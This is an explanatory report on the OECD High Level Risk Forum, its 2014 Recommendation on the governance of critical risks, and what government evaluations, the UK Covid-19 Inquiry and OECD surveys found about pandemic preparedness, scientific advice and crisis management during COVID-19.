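# The OECD High Level Risk Forum and the lessons of government responses to COVID-19

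## What the Forum is and how the pandemic entered its work

The OECD High Level Risk Forum is a body in which senior officials compare how their countries manage risks of national significance, such as earthquakes, terrorist attacks, major cyberattacks and pandemics. It belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares public policies and advises governments on them. COVID-19 was the first critical risk to strike all of the Forum's members at about the same time. The OECD has since collected governments' own evaluations of how they coped, surveyed officials on what has changed, and applied some of the conclusions to other risks, including artificial intelligence.

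### Comparison and advice, without enforcement

The OECD launched the Forum in 2011. In evidence to a British government review, the OECD described it as a platform where policymakers and senior executives from the public and private sectors could prepare better for large shocks to the economy and society. It sits under the Public Governance Committee, one of the committees through which member governments steer the OECD's work. Most of those who attend are risk managers from governments and companies, and selected academics, think tanks and non-governmental organisations also contribute, according to PreventionWeb's *7th OECD High Level Risk Forum*, a notice for the December 2017 meeting. In June 2023 the chair was Caitlin Durkovich, a deputy homeland security adviser on the United States National Security Council. Marsh McLennan, which sells insurance broking and risk advice, is a "strategic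 partner" of the Forum and was involved throughout its first review of countries' progress.

The OECD produces comparisons across countries, in-depth peer reviews of single countries and research on particular themes for the Forum's members. Early peer reviews covered Japan, Italy, France and Mexico, and the research includes a 2012 framework for assessing and financing disaster risk, made with the G20. The OECD also drafts standards, the most important of which is a Recommendation.

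An OECD Recommendation is a legal instrument, but it is not legally binding, and governments face no penalty for ignoring one. The OECD (2026) describes it as a political commitment, with an expectation that the countries adopting it "will do their best to implement" it. The OECD relies on comparison among peers. It asks every country the same questions, writes up the answers and reports to its Council, the governing body. This process is inexpensive and keeps officials talking, but most of the information comes from the governments under examination, which makes it a less reliable guide to how well prepared a country is.

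### The 2014 Recommendation

Officials in the Forum developed the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks*, which the Council adopted on 6 May 2014. Several crises had crossed borders in the preceding years, including the H1N1 influenza outbreak, the volcanic ash cloud over Europe and the 2011 earthquake in Japan. All OECD members have adopted the text, as have Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia. The OECD calls these 41 countries Adherents.

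The Council defined a critical risk as a threat or hazard of the greatest strategic significance, judged by its likelihood and the national significance of the disruption it would cause. The definition covers sudden events such as industrial accidents, steady pressures such as organised crime, and events with a gradual onset, for which the Council gave pandemics as its example. The standard therefore covered pandemics from the start, almost six years before COVID-19.

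The Recommendation has five principles, with a long series of actions under each. In short form, and with one action apiece, they are:

1. Govern all critical risks together, whatever the hazard and across borders. A government writes a national strategy that makes clear who is responsible for protecting people and assets against each risk.
2. Build preparedness through foresight, risk assessment and financial planning. A government draws up a national risk assessment, which compares the main risks to the country by likelihood and impact, and revises it as events and new information come in.
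3. Raise awareness of critical risks, so that households, businesses and international partners invest in prevention. A government might use regulation or tax policy to encourage power, transport and telecommunications operators to keep reserve capacity.
4. Develop the capacity to adapt during a crisis. A government prepares crisis cells, teams that it can mobilise quickly to work out the options for action.
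5. Be transparent and accountable about decisions on risk, and keep learning from experience and science. After a crisis, a government reviews how its preparations and response performed and changes its plans accordingly.

The principles are more demanding in detail than in summary, and two provisions matter especially for COVID-19. One, under the second principle, is that the results of horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new risks), risk assessment and early warning should "feed directly into timely decision making". A government that publishes an excellent risk assessment but does not act on it, for example by buying protective equipment, has not met this provision.

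The other provision concerns "sense making", the Council's term for working out what kind of crisis is taking shape, how large it is and how it might develop. Governments should set up mechanisms for this in advance, so that national leaders can base their decisions on reliable, coordinated expert advice. The standard therefore makes scientific advice part of crisis management, and a government has to organise that advice before it knows which scientists it will need.

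The Council also asked governments to set goals for every phase of what disaster managers call the risk management cycle. The 2014 text lists prevention, mitigation, response, recovery and rehabilitation. For COVID-19 a simpler division into preparedness, crisis management, and response and recovery is more useful:

- Preparedness is what a government does before the event. It assesses risks, watches for warnings, trains people and secures supplies.
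- Crisis management is how a government decides and coordinates once the event has begun: who leads, which experts they hear, how ministries and regions work together, and what they tell the public.
- Response and recovery covers the measures themselves and the repair of the damage. In a pandemic that means restrictions on contact, medical care and economic support, and later such things as making up for lost schooling.

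The sequence is a cycle because the lessons of one crisis should alter the risk assessment for the next. The phases are fairly distinct for an earthquake, but they overlap in a pandemic that arrives in waves, where a government may be recovering from one wave, managing a second and preparing for a third. Some findings about COVID-19 could therefore reasonably fit under more than one heading.

### What the OECD had warned of before 2020

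The OECD was already studying pandemics when the Forum began. In 2009 its International Futures Programme started a project called Future Global Shocks, with case studies on pandemics, financial crises, cyber risks, geomagnetic storms and social unrest. Harvey Rubin of the University of Pennsylvania wrote the paper on pandemics, which appeared in January 2011.

*Dramatic lack of planning harming pandemic preparation* (Taylor, 2011) reports Rubin's main complaint, that there was hardly any planning for how the world would produce and distribute medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. Rubin attributed part of this failure to countries not sharing data on pandemic risks in real time and in compatible form. Without effective surveillance, it was difficult to project which strain of an emerging disease posed the greatest threat, and therefore to create the right countermeasure.

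Rubin proposed an International Compact for Infectious Diseases. Manufacturing Chemist's *Global action needed to tackle pandemics* (2011) lists its four "missions": shared information systems for monitoring disease, a network of basic research centres, more capacity to make and distribute vaccines and treatments, and common standards for laboratories and regulators. To pay for the products, Rubin pointed to an existing proposal for a health impact fund. Countries would contribute a share of their national income to the fund, which would pay developers in proportion to each product's effect on global health. The products would sell at the lowest cost of production.

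The OECD generalised the point in the project's main report, also from 2011. It listed gaps in surveillance, readily available countermeasures, back-up systems and trained staff. It also noted that ordinary disaster planning tends to overlook how few countries can lend resources to their neighbours in a global shock, when many are managing their own crises at once. Mutual aid works after a flood in one country because its neighbours are unaffected and can send help.

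Rubin's paper was right about the supply problem, though it did not forecast a coronavirus in 2020. In a background note to the 2022 French reissue of its 2014 Recommendation, *Recommandation du Conseil sur la gouvernance des risques majeurs*, the OECD described national stocks of essential supplies as heavily reduced or exhausted during the pandemic. Vaccines went better than Rubin's paper gave reason to expect, arriving years ahead of the usual timetable. *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, the OECD's second review of how Adherents carry out the Recommendation, attributes this speed to massive public funding, emergency authorisation and investment in distribution. Governments seem to have paid in a hurry for some of the measures Rubin had wanted them to plan in advance.

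The second set of warnings came from the Forum's own monitoring. The Council had asked for a report on implementation within three years of the Recommendation's adoption. In 2016 the OECD surveyed 34 countries through the Forum, and in 2018 it reported the results to the Council in *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (sometimes called "the 2017 Report" in later OECD publications). According to the OECD's summary, implementation was strong on three of the five principles, but there were gaps in reducing disaster risk, especially in the resilience of critical infrastructure, and in continuous learning from past crises. According to Marsh McLennan, several countries were also struggling to make policies that crossed administrative and territorial borders.

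Those findings were useful two years before a pandemic, but the overall conclusion was too optimistic. The OECD concluded that, with a few exceptions, Adherents could control the local impacts of disasters without long disruption to the social order or damage spreading to the whole economy. That may well have been true of the storms and floods that governments had in mind when they answered the survey, but it was a poor guide to a worldwide shock. In 2020 the falls in trade and output were among the largest since the Second World War.

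The Forum had also set aside part of a day at its 7th meeting to discuss how to make better use of scientific advice during transnational crises. At least some of the officials who needed such advice in early 2020 were therefore familiar with the subject, though familiarity among risk managers did not mean that each government had a working advisory system.

### The 10th meeting and after

The OECD's calendar lists the Forum's 9th meeting on 9 December 2019 and its 10th on 2 December 2020, so nearly the whole first year of the pandemic fell between them. Three of the seven topics the OECD lists for the 10th meeting have COVID-19 in the title. They covered managing other disasters during a pandemic, rapid adaptation and its lessons, and critical risks in general under pandemic conditions. The first was a practical concern because fires and floods continued during the pandemic.

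The officials also discussed related problems: the security of supply of goods and essential services, cyber threats to governments, indicators for the resilience of critical infrastructure, and ways to identify "emerging" and "horizon" risks. The Forum formally adopted a Statement that, according to the OECD's summary, recognised recovery from the crisis as an opportunity to formulate lessons and strengthen cooperation. The lessons came later, mostly from other parts of the OECD.

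In its 2022 background note, the OECD argued that the Recommendation suited the pandemic. It said that partnerships with companies could show where a broken supply chain would damage other sectors, and that the same information about dependencies could help a government identify the workers it must keep at work during a lockdown. It also cited the guidance on crisis management, for leaders who had to decide quickly under great uncertainty and whose public account of the crisis would affect how people behaved. The OECD was arguing for a standard it had issued itself, and the note does not establish that countries which followed the standard did better.

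From 2022 the Forum paid increasing attention to emerging critical risks, which are either new risks or familiar ones that arise under unfamiliar conditions. This work began with a June 2022 workshop on artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, according to the OECD's *Emerging Critical Risks* (2023), the agenda for a Forum webinar.

### Who wrote the later documents

It is easy to credit the Forum with everything the OECD has published on COVID-19 and critical risks, and the credit is often wrong. The Forum's delegates discuss, answer surveys and comment on proposals. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, do most of the writing. The two overlap in practice: Jack Radisch, the official whom the OECD gives as the contact for Forum meetings, also heads its Risk Governance Unit and co-ordinated the second progress report. The main documents since the pandemic are these:

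- January 2022: the OECD's *First lessons from government evaluations of COVID-19 responses* (2022), a synthesis of 67 evaluations that governments produced in the first 15 months of the pandemic. The Secretariat wrote it and used the 2014 Recommendation to frame it. The text does not name the Forum as author.
- 2024: the OECD's *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, a seven-step procedure. The Secretariat circulated the proposal in 2023, after the Forum's 12th meeting in December 2022, and planned to draw on the Forum's technical experts under the oversight of the Public Governance Committee. Members welcomed the result at the 13th meeting, as the OECD records.
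- 2024 onwards: papers that support or apply the framework. Polchar and Alfonzo Santamaria (2024), in *Mapping emerging critical risks*, surveyed future risks, and Polchar, in *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, proposed a method for finding them. Both are OECD working papers under their authors' names. The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* compares Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States. The connection to the Forum in each case runs through the framework.
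- January 2026: a draft revision of the 2014 Recommendation, which the OECD opened to public comment from 13 January to 14 February. The OECD was preparing the text with input from several of its bodies. After the consultation, a final draft would need the approval of the Public Governance Committee and adoption by the Council.
- 2026: *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, the second progress report. Radisch and Alfonzo Santamaria were its main authors, in the OECD's Public Governance Directorate. Its link to the Forum is the closest of any document here, since the OECD ran both of the underlying surveys through the Forum, and delegates helped to design the questions as well as answering them.

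## What 67 government evaluations found

The OECD began its work on the lessons of COVID-19 by asking member countries for the evaluations their governments had already made of themselves. By May 2021 it had more than 256 contributions from 31 countries. It had sent the request to national auditors, parliamentary budget offices and the offices that serve heads of government, so many of the contributors were people whose job is to scrutinize ministries.

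The Secretariat then selected documents that were evaluations, concerned the COVID-19 crisis, and were public or otherwise available. It excluded compliance audits and monitoring reports because, in the OECD's view, they do not show what worked and why. This left 67 evaluations from 18 countries. Staff used software to help them tag passages by subject and find recurring themes. Where several evaluators had reached the same conclusion and the evidence seemed robust enough, the Secretariat wrote it up as a "key insight". It identified 14 key insights: one on preparedness, five on crisis management, and eight on response and recovery.

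An evaluation could cover several subjects, so these counts overlap:

| Subject | Evaluations, out of 67 |
|---|---|
| Pandemic protocols | 22 |
| Risk anticipation | 21 |
| Preparedness of critical sectors, mainly health | 11 |
| Scientific advice (8 countries) | 13 |
| Crisis communication | 20 |
| Involvement of local government, business and citizens | 16 |
| Economic and financial support | 45 |
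| Social policies | 35 |
| Health measures | 27 |
| Lockdowns and other restrictions | 27 |

Evaluators wrote about economic support four times as often as about the preparedness of critical sectors. The Secretariat suggested that evaluations of health systems might come in calmer times, because hospitals were still dealing with the crisis.

### Anticipation and preparedness

The OECD concluded that COVID-19 was not a "black swan", because most national risk assessments had anticipated some form of pandemic. Many countries had still overlooked the lessons of earlier outbreaks such as SARS and H1N1. The OECD's first key insight is that most countries had invested too little in anticipating risks and in critical sectors to be adequately prepared.

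Governments lacked systems to monitor infection rates and other health indicators, and they lacked in-house experts to review the figures and advise decision-makers. Evaluators in Canada, Denmark, France and the United States called for better anticipation and more systematic horizon scanning. Results on stocks of masks and other protective equipment varied widely between countries, but the recommendations were fairly uniform: buying from several sources, basing the size of the stock on a thorough risk assessment, and regularly checking both the stock and national production.

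Emergency plans and training were also weak. In France, an independent national mission found that risk assessments had focused on terrorist attacks and the authorities had held few pandemic drills in recent years. Evaluators in France and elsewhere wanted governments to work with the organisations concerned to write detailed, current plans that set out each organisation's role.

The Canadian case is more mixed. Canada's Auditor General credited the Public Health Agency with learning from the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, after which it developed protocols and national guidance. The OECD presents this as good practice, but it also cites the same audit among those that found weaknesses in anticipation, emergency planning and the reporting of health data. This fits the OECD's remark that standard procedures are not enough without drills, staff lending and co-operation between agencies.

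The part of the insight about critical sectors is less well supported. Only 11 evaluations covered them, and the OECD wrote that robust evidence was still lacking. It noted that just 7 of 34 countries in the Forum's pre-pandemic survey had counted health care as critical infrastructure. That is a good reason for concern, but it does not show how well hospitals and suppliers had prepared.

### Scientific advice

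Many governments created scientific committees in response to COVID-19, some as early as January 2020. Evaluators generally judged that these committees improved decisions on complex issues. The French independent mission found that they had made up for a lack of expertise and analysis inside government.

Committees' access to information was a common problem, reported by evaluators in France, New Zealand and the United States. Poor access is a serious handicap in the early weeks of an epidemic, when published research is scarce and hospitals, laboratories and ministries hold the most useful figures.

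Evaluators in Belgium, France and Switzerland criticised scientific committees for having too few practitioners and civil society representatives, who might have known whether a measure was workable in a care home or acceptable to the people it affected. The Danish expert group wanted governments to formalise how they consult such committees and to be open about the evidence.

A separate French mission, which reviewed the quality of crisis management in 2020, thought the way expertise was organised was part of the difficulty. Several public health bodies each had some of the relevant knowledge, which may have made it harder to pool. The mission suggested that an agile scientific council would compensate for the rigidity of the older institutions. In 2018, the OECD had already reported that countries recognised a need for stronger national arrangements for scientific advice in emergencies.

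### Co-ordination, communication and support

Governments set up inter-agency committees quickly, but evaluators often found their mandates unclear and their roles overlapping. The OECD's most concrete example is the French interministerial crisis unit, which other ministries regarded as an instrument of the Interior Ministry. They therefore stayed away or sent junior staff who could not make commitments on their behalf. National and local governments also shared information poorly. Evaluators praised the frequency and variety of public messages but found them inconsistent. Guidance on masks changed so fast that frontline staff did not always follow it.

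Economic support was generally fast and imprecise. The United States launched a programme of forgivable loans to businesses within a week of passing its main relief law, and the British scheme for the self-employed opened two weeks early and reached 77% of those potentially eligible. To move this quickly, several governments accepted a higher risk of fraud and used tax records from earlier years to decide who qualified, which excluded people who had recently started a business. Evaluators in Colombia, Israel and Italy found that government help reduced the effect of the crisis on the poorest, while in Costa Rica some people who qualified for a cash benefit never received it. The few evaluations of school closures concluded that schools should stay open as much as possible. Almost all the evaluators thought it too early to judge the long-term costs, such as defaults on state-guaranteed loans,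 which the French mission put at 5%.

### How much the agreement proves

The key insights are based on 53 of the 67 evaluations. Of these, 36 were ex post, made after a measure had ended or a phase had passed, and 17 were ex durante, made while a measure was running. The other 14 evaluations were ex ante assessments of what a policy might do.

Governments chose what to submit, and 13 of the 31 countries that replied sent nothing that passed the three tests. The annex lists 10 evaluations from France, 8 from the United States, and 7 each from the United Kingdom, Israel and Norway, which together make up 39 of the 67. Seven of the French evaluations came from the Court of Accounts, five of the American ones from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and all the Norwegian ones from two expert groups, so the number of independent judgements is well below 67. The OECD cites four evaluations,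 each from a different country, for the recommendation on better anticipation and horizon scanning.

Few of the evaluators were assessing their own work. National auditors wrote 28 of the evaluations, according to the OECD's *Policy evaluation in times of crisis* (2022), a follow-up paper on the same sample. Auditors have no stake in defending a health ministry, and they are good at checking whether a plan existed, whether masks were in the warehouse and whether payments reached the right people. They are less able to estimate how many infections a measure prevented.

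When auditors in several countries report that plans were out of date, their agreement is good evidence of a common weakness, because they could check the plans. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a remedy works. For example, to test the finding that scientific committees improved decisions, an evaluator would have to compare a government's decisions with those it would have made without the committee, or with those of a similar country that had none. The OECD reports no such comparison. Evaluators who watched similar committees advise on the same virus at the same time could all have formed the same favourable impression, whether or not the committees changed the outcome.

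Studies that measure effects against a comparison of this kind are called impact evaluations, and according to a note in the synthesis, the sample contained no ex post ones. This is not quite consistent with the text, which describes an impact evaluation of a Colombian cash transfer. Colombia's planning department found that the transfer made households more likely to keep some income and did not discourage work. Even if this study counts as an exception, it does not cover preparedness or scientific advice. In the follow-up paper, the OECD counted 29 evaluations that dealt with impact, but half of them were forecasts. Only four considered proportionality, which is central to judging lockdowns.

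The counts need some caution. The synthesis counts 22 evaluations of crisis governance in its text but 11 under a chart. It concludes that evaluators concentrated on relevance and efficiency and much less on effectiveness, whereas the follow-up paper counts 42 evaluations that addressed effectiveness and 11 that addressed relevance. The two papers probably classified the same material differently, since "effectiveness" can mean that a payment arrived on time or that it kept a firm in business.

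The OECD anticipated much of this criticism. It wrote that it was not trying to evaluate countries' responses, that all the insights needed further investigation, and that its conclusions were preliminary because the pandemic was continuing and governments had not finished their own evaluations. This is a fair reply, and it makes the later evaluations important.

### What later evaluations found on preparedness

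The OECD's *Evaluation of Luxembourg's COVID-19 Response* (2022) reviewed the country's whole response at its government's request. It drew on interviews, administrative data and surveys of municipalities, schools and hospitals, so it had more original evidence than the synthesis. However, it is not an independent check, because the OECD built on the synthesis and worked closely with the High Commission for National Protection, the body that co-ordinated Luxembourg's crisis management.

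Luxembourg's preparedness fit the general pattern. Its risk assessment included a new strain of avian influenza spreading among people. The scenario was good in several respects, with waves lasting two to three months, a second wave worse than the first, and a wait of at least three to six months for a vaccine. But officials ranked a pandemic as less likely than natural hazards, terrorism, cyber-attacks and disruptions to essential services, so exercises and training dealt with other risks. According to the OECD chapter *Emergency anticipation and preparedness in Luxembourg*, the government did not formally add the lessons of H1N1, SARS, MERS or Ebola to its influenza plan, and its stock of protective equipment was insufficient.

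The OECD nevertheless considers Luxembourg well organised, with 11 of the 12 features on its checklist for a mature crisis management system. Only the training of ministers was missing. The checklist is evidently easy to satisfy. The OECD credited Luxembourg with a system for processing intelligence, even though it found elsewhere in the review that the country had no adequate system for monitoring a pandemic and had to build one in March 2020. Having these features seems to have helped officials improvise quickly, without ensuring that they had prepared for a pandemic.

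The OECD's evidence that Luxembourg acted quickly is also weaker than it looks. The prime minister activated the crisis unit on 1 March 2020, the day of the country's first case, and the OECD calls this the first activation among European countries. But its table shows that Austria and Germany acted on 27 February and France on 29 February. Luxembourg was first only when the time is counted from each country's first detected case, which favours countries the virus reached late.

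The Luxembourg review adds most on critical sectors, where the synthesis had the least evidence. Since 2018, Luxembourg had required operators of critical infrastructure to include pandemics in their continuity plans, and these operators avoided large-scale disruption. The definition of critical infrastructure did not include childcare, cleaning, security or cash transport. Most providers of such essential services had to write their plans during the crisis, and the OECD recommended broadening the definition to cover them.

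The OECD contrasts Luxembourg with Korea, where an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in 2015. Korea then increased its epidemic intelligence officers from 34 to 124, created an emergency operations centre and introduced a fast procedure for approving diagnostic tests. The OECD regards these reforms as critical to Korea's response in 2020, although one country's success cannot show which of them mattered. The comparison suggests governments learn more readily from an outbreak at home than from one abroad.

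The United Kingdom provides a more independent check. Judging by their titles, none of its seven evaluations in the 2022 synthesis was mainly about national preparedness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, held hearings from June 2023 to March 2026 and devoted its first report, in July 2024, to that subject. In her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett said that the government had never properly tested its 2011 pandemic strategy and did not apply or adapt it when COVID-19 came.

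The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that Britain had prepared for the "wrong pandemic", influenza. The inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic was also foreseeable, but that the country had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could scale up, according to City A.M.'s *Covid-19 Inquiry*. These findings mainly correct the OECD's first insight, which implies that governments saw the risk and then failed to invest. In Britain, and to some extent in Luxembourg, the risk assessment was itself too narrow. More spending on the same influenza plan would probably have helped with masks more than with mass testing.

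The UK Covid-19 Inquiry therefore wants British governments to stop relying on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. They should assess a range of scenarios, consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with one, and examine how risks might combine. Its other recommendations turn the OECD's general advice into duties with deadlines:

- The four governments of the UK should hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering everything from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years.
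- After any civil emergency exercise, each government should publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it.
- The UK government should create an independent statutory body to assess preparedness and advise on it.

All four governments replied by the inquiry's deadline in January 2025 and have sent updates since. A reply is weak evidence that a government has learned, and the American record suggests that change is slow at best. According to the OECD, the US Government Accountability Office had made 279 recommendations on the federal response to COVID-19 by March 2022, of which the government had fully implemented 61.

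### What later evaluations found on scientific advice

Luxembourg's COVID-19 Task Force, which public research institutes formed on their own initiative, had no trouble obtaining data, an exception to one of the patterns in the synthesis. In *The management of the COVID-19 crisis in Luxembourg*, another chapter of the review, the OECD also says the task force had a wider range of disciplines than many other countries' committees, which consisted only of medical and public health experts. Luxembourg's small size probably helped. It has only four hospitals, and officials, researchers and doctors could agree quickly on what to report.

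The Task Force's weaknesses were in its governance. Because it had formed informally, outsiders could not tell how it had chosen its members, and it had no set procedure for reaching its opinions. It published most of these but withheld dissenting ones so that the government would receive coherent advice. It did not include civil society, and the OECD would also have liked it to include experts in ethics and rights. The OECD recommended a permanent advisory system and the publication of minutes and dissenting opinions, as in Ireland. The synthesis had mainly called for more varied expertise, so the recommendation of a permanent system goes beyond it.

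The OECD offered Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together experts under the government's chief scientific adviser when a crisis requires it, as a model for that body. It did so in a 2015 report, so its description of SAGE does not cover the group's performance in the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended "red teams", groups from outside government and the civil service who would challenge the evidence, policies and advice on preparing for emergencies. A standing committee saves time at the start of a crisis, but its members can still share a mistaken assumption, and Britain's concentration on influenza shows how much harm that can do.

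The inquiry also went further than the OECD on data. The synthesis describes committees' lack of access to data once the crisis had begun. The inquiry recommended that the government set up secure data sharing in advance and test it in exercises. It also recommended "hibernated" research projects, which scientists would prepare beforehand and start when a pandemic arrives. These could show how common a new virus is, which public health measures work and which groups suffer most. They would supply some of the impact evidence that the 67 evaluations lacked.

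The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its second report, on political decision-making, on 20 November 2025. By the time of the mandatory lockdown on 23 March 2020, all four UK governments had "clear and compelling advice" to impose one, according to *COVID verdict*, an account of the findings by the local news site NEN. The inquiry concluded that their earlier failure to act promptly and effectively had put them in that position. The synthesis's nearest finding, that countries closed their borders quickly, is more favourable, though the OECD warned that this might depend heavily on the country.

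## What surveys of governments found

The OECD asked every participating government the same questions for *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, its second progress report on the 2014 Recommendation. The answers are less detailed than an audit, but they give a better idea of how common each weakness was than the 67 evaluations do. Only some countries had written evaluations, and each evaluator chose what to examine.

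### Who answered

The OECD ran two questionnaires through the Forum. One covered which critical risks a government had assessed, whom it had told about them, how it practised its plans, and what it did after a disaster. The other covered the resilience of critical infrastructure. The OECD dates both to 2022–25 but attributes its charts on pandemic planning to a 2022 questionnaire, so those results are already several years old. Officials were also describing their pre-2020 planning with hindsight.

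The OECD gives the number of countries as 34 in its abstract, but most counts in the chapters are out of 27 and a few are out of 26. Most likely, 34 countries answered at least one questionnaire and 27 answered the one on critical risks, though the 34 could also be left over from the 2016 survey, which had 34 countries. The right number for the COVID-19 findings is 27, which leaves out 14 of the 41 Adherents.

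### Governments had mostly assessed influenza

All but one of the respondents had assessed a human pandemic as a critical risk before COVID-19. Twenty-one of the 27 had assessed influenza, but only 7 had assessed a coronavirus, and 9 had assessed some other type of pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's criticism that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic therefore applies to most of the countries in the survey.

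Governments had reason to know about the risk from coronaviruses. The OECD also asked whether they had reviewed their pandemic plans before 2020 because of outbreaks such as MERS, Zika and Ebola, and 20 said they had. MERS is caused by a coronavirus, but only 7 governments had assessed a coronavirus pandemic. At least 13 had therefore reviewed their plans without adding that scenario.

The damage done by the focus on influenza is harder to judge. The OECD reports that 24 of the 27 had used their risk assessment to write a pandemic response plan, and that respondents generally found the plans useful for communication within government and advice to the public. About a third said the provisions on isolation, quarantine and vaccines were less useful than the more general ones. The OECD suggests the influenza scenario as a possible cause. An influenza plan was evidently much better than no plan,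 but it seems to have been weakest on the measures that depend most on how a particular virus behaves.

Few plans included travel restrictions, screening of travellers, or help for citizens stranded abroad. The OECD found this surprising, because the International Health Regulations, the main international agreement on cross-border health threats, cover these subjects and the World Health Organization (WHO) had issued extensive guidance on them.

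Governments mostly kept the assessments to themselves. Officials across government received the results in 21 countries, but voluntary organisations received them in only 11, although national plans often relied on those organisations for help. The OECD thinks that more readers might have questioned whether the assessments underestimated the effects on health and the economy. This is plausible, since a care charity would probably have noticed a plan that ignored care homes, but nobody can check it now. In Portugal, the public can raise such questions, because authorities consulting on an emergency plan must publish a summary of the national risk assessment and give people at least 30 days to comment.

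Before COVID-19, 68% of respondents had practised their pandemic plans, nearly always with senior civil servants and technical experts. Ministers took part in only two-fifths of the countries that held exercises, and heads of government in fewer than a third. Trade unions took part least often, so the exercises had little input from the supermarket, transport and hospital workers who would have to keep working during a lockdown.

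### From assessment to spending

The OECD's main criticism of risk anticipation is that governments had trouble turning existing assessments into decisions that required large public investments, such as stockpiles, a wider choice of suppliers, and spare capacity to make essential goods. It sees the same failure in the gas and fuel shortages that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that the problem is not limited to health ministries.

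In 2022, Latvia's State Audit Office found that requests for money to build up material reserves had gone unfunded for four years. When the pandemic came, the government bought protective equipment through the defence sector because the civil protection system, which was supposed to hold the reserves, could not supply it.

Part of the explanation is probably that a national risk assessment does not give a finance ministry the information it needs to make spending decisions. To decide on a stockpile, a government needs to know what it would cost, how much harm it would prevent, and whether the same money would do more elsewhere. Few respondents said they used cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for investments in reducing risk. Most Adherents had not defined the core capabilities they would need in any major disaster, so they often had no list to budget against. Reserves also cost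 money every year and look wasteful in years without a crisis.

The penalties for neglect are weak too. Only 12 of the 27 governments had a body responsible for holding others accountable for managing critical risks. Six governments said such a body could hold formal inquiries and summon witnesses, five said it could refer complaints to the courts, and one said it could fine an agency. These bodies look into failures to prepare, but mostly they can only give advice or issue directives, and an agency may face no penalty for ignoring either.

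### Scientific advice before and after the pandemic

Less than two years before the COVID-19 pandemic began, the OECD published *Scientific Advice During Crises* (2018), which included recommendations on scientific advice in a pandemic. The OECD's Global Science Forum, which works on science policy, produced it with the High Level Risk Forum. The project combined a survey of 18 countries and the European Union with a workshop in September 2017 at Wilton Park, an English conference centre. Fifty scientists, policymakers and crisis managers from twenty countries attended the workshop and worked through real and simulated crises, including outbreaks of infectious disease.

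The organisers had trouble finding the right people to answer the survey. The OECD treated this as a finding, because a foreign ministry in the first week of an epidemic was unlikely to identify another government's crisis advisers more easily than researchers who had months to look. When the Forum discussed the workshop in December 2017, crisis managers asked for timely, consistent advice and for advisers to be accountable.

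The report made 13 recommendations. The ones that matter most for COVID-19 are:

- Every country should have a national mechanism for scientific advice in crises, with access to several disciplines. It should maintain and test the mechanism in calm periods and provide dedicated funding for this.
- Countries should name contact points for scientific advice and share the details with each other.
- Governments and scientists should agree common standards for exchanging data, especially for new and complex crises.
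- Scientists and crisis managers should hold regular exercises together, both at home and across borders.
- Evaluations after a crisis should look specifically at how scientific advice worked.

On the first of these, 24 of the 27 respondents to the later survey said that they had arrangements to mobilise expertise from several disciplines, which the OECD calls significant progress. But the governments answered in 2022, after two years in which nearly all of them had urgently needed such arrangements, so their answers do not establish how many had a working mechanism in January 2020. The OECD is also unclear on this point. It writes that policymakers in many cases relied on committees that pre-dated the crisis, but later that only a limited number of countries used existing structures. The second statement fits better with the government evaluations, in which committees were usually created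 for the crisis.

Some of the new arrangements were also temporary. The OECD's featured example is Austria's GECKO commission, which brought together scientists and practitioners, usually advised every two weeks, and published its assessments. Austria closed it in March 2023. Switzerland replaced its COVID-19 task force with an advisory panel that could comment on the revision of its epidemics law, so some of the experience could inform the revised law.

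Governments fell furthest short of the 2018 recommendations in rehearsing for crises. Fewer than half of respondents had rehearsed how they would communicate measures to the public in a pandemic, and fewer still had rehearsed how they would obtain scientific advice. In exercises for other crises, too, scientific advice, international early warning and international monitoring were among the functions governments tested least. Scientists attended most pandemic exercises, but their attendance does not show that the exercises tested how a question reaches the right laboratory and how the answer gets back to a minister.

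Governments made more progress on collecting data to make sense of a crisis. In March 2020 Poland built a system that mapped people in quarantine and vacant hospital beds and could simulate the course of the epidemic. It adapted the system to track refugee flows and fuel reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United Kingdom set up a National Situation Centre to combine government and commercial data during crises. The OECD still found that governments struggled to monitor whether their measures against COVID-19 were working, and to acknowledge and communicate uncertainty. Collecting more data does not necessarily help governments acknowledge or communicate uncertainty, and a polished dashboard can make this harder.

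The gap between having arrangements and using them was widest in international co-operation. Every respondent exchanged knowledge about crisis management with other countries, and most had a defined process for working with them in a crisis. Yet the OECD ranks co-operation among the least developed and least exercised parts of crisis management. The better examples built on existing relationships. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had signed a memorandum on cross-border crises in 2006, and their crisis centres stayed in constant contact throughout the pandemic. The heads of European crisis centres founded a wider network in September 2021, more than a year into the pandemic.

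### Why the reviews did not become routine

Many governments reviewed how they had handled COVID-19, but most have no permanent process for learning from crises. In follow-up interviews with the OECD, some officials said they had delayed their reviews because ministries were busy with the war in Ukraine. Several said their country had no mechanism for turning a lesson into a change of strategy or policy.

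The survey answers suggest a third reason: most governments do not follow up. Fourteen of the 27 governments used the results of post-disaster reviews to revise emergency plans, but only 9 tracked whether anyone had carried out the recommendations. Revising a plan is easier because the agency that wrote it can usually do so on its own. A recommendation to change building rules, hospital capacity or the budget needs other ministries to act, and it will probably lapse if no one is responsible for checking on it a year later.

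Most of the reviews dealt with the emergency response, such as rescue work, co-ordination and the media, and relatively few dealt with recovery. Governments also learn mainly through exercises, which are much better at revealing problems such as an out-of-date phone list than at showing that a country should have spent more on prevention.

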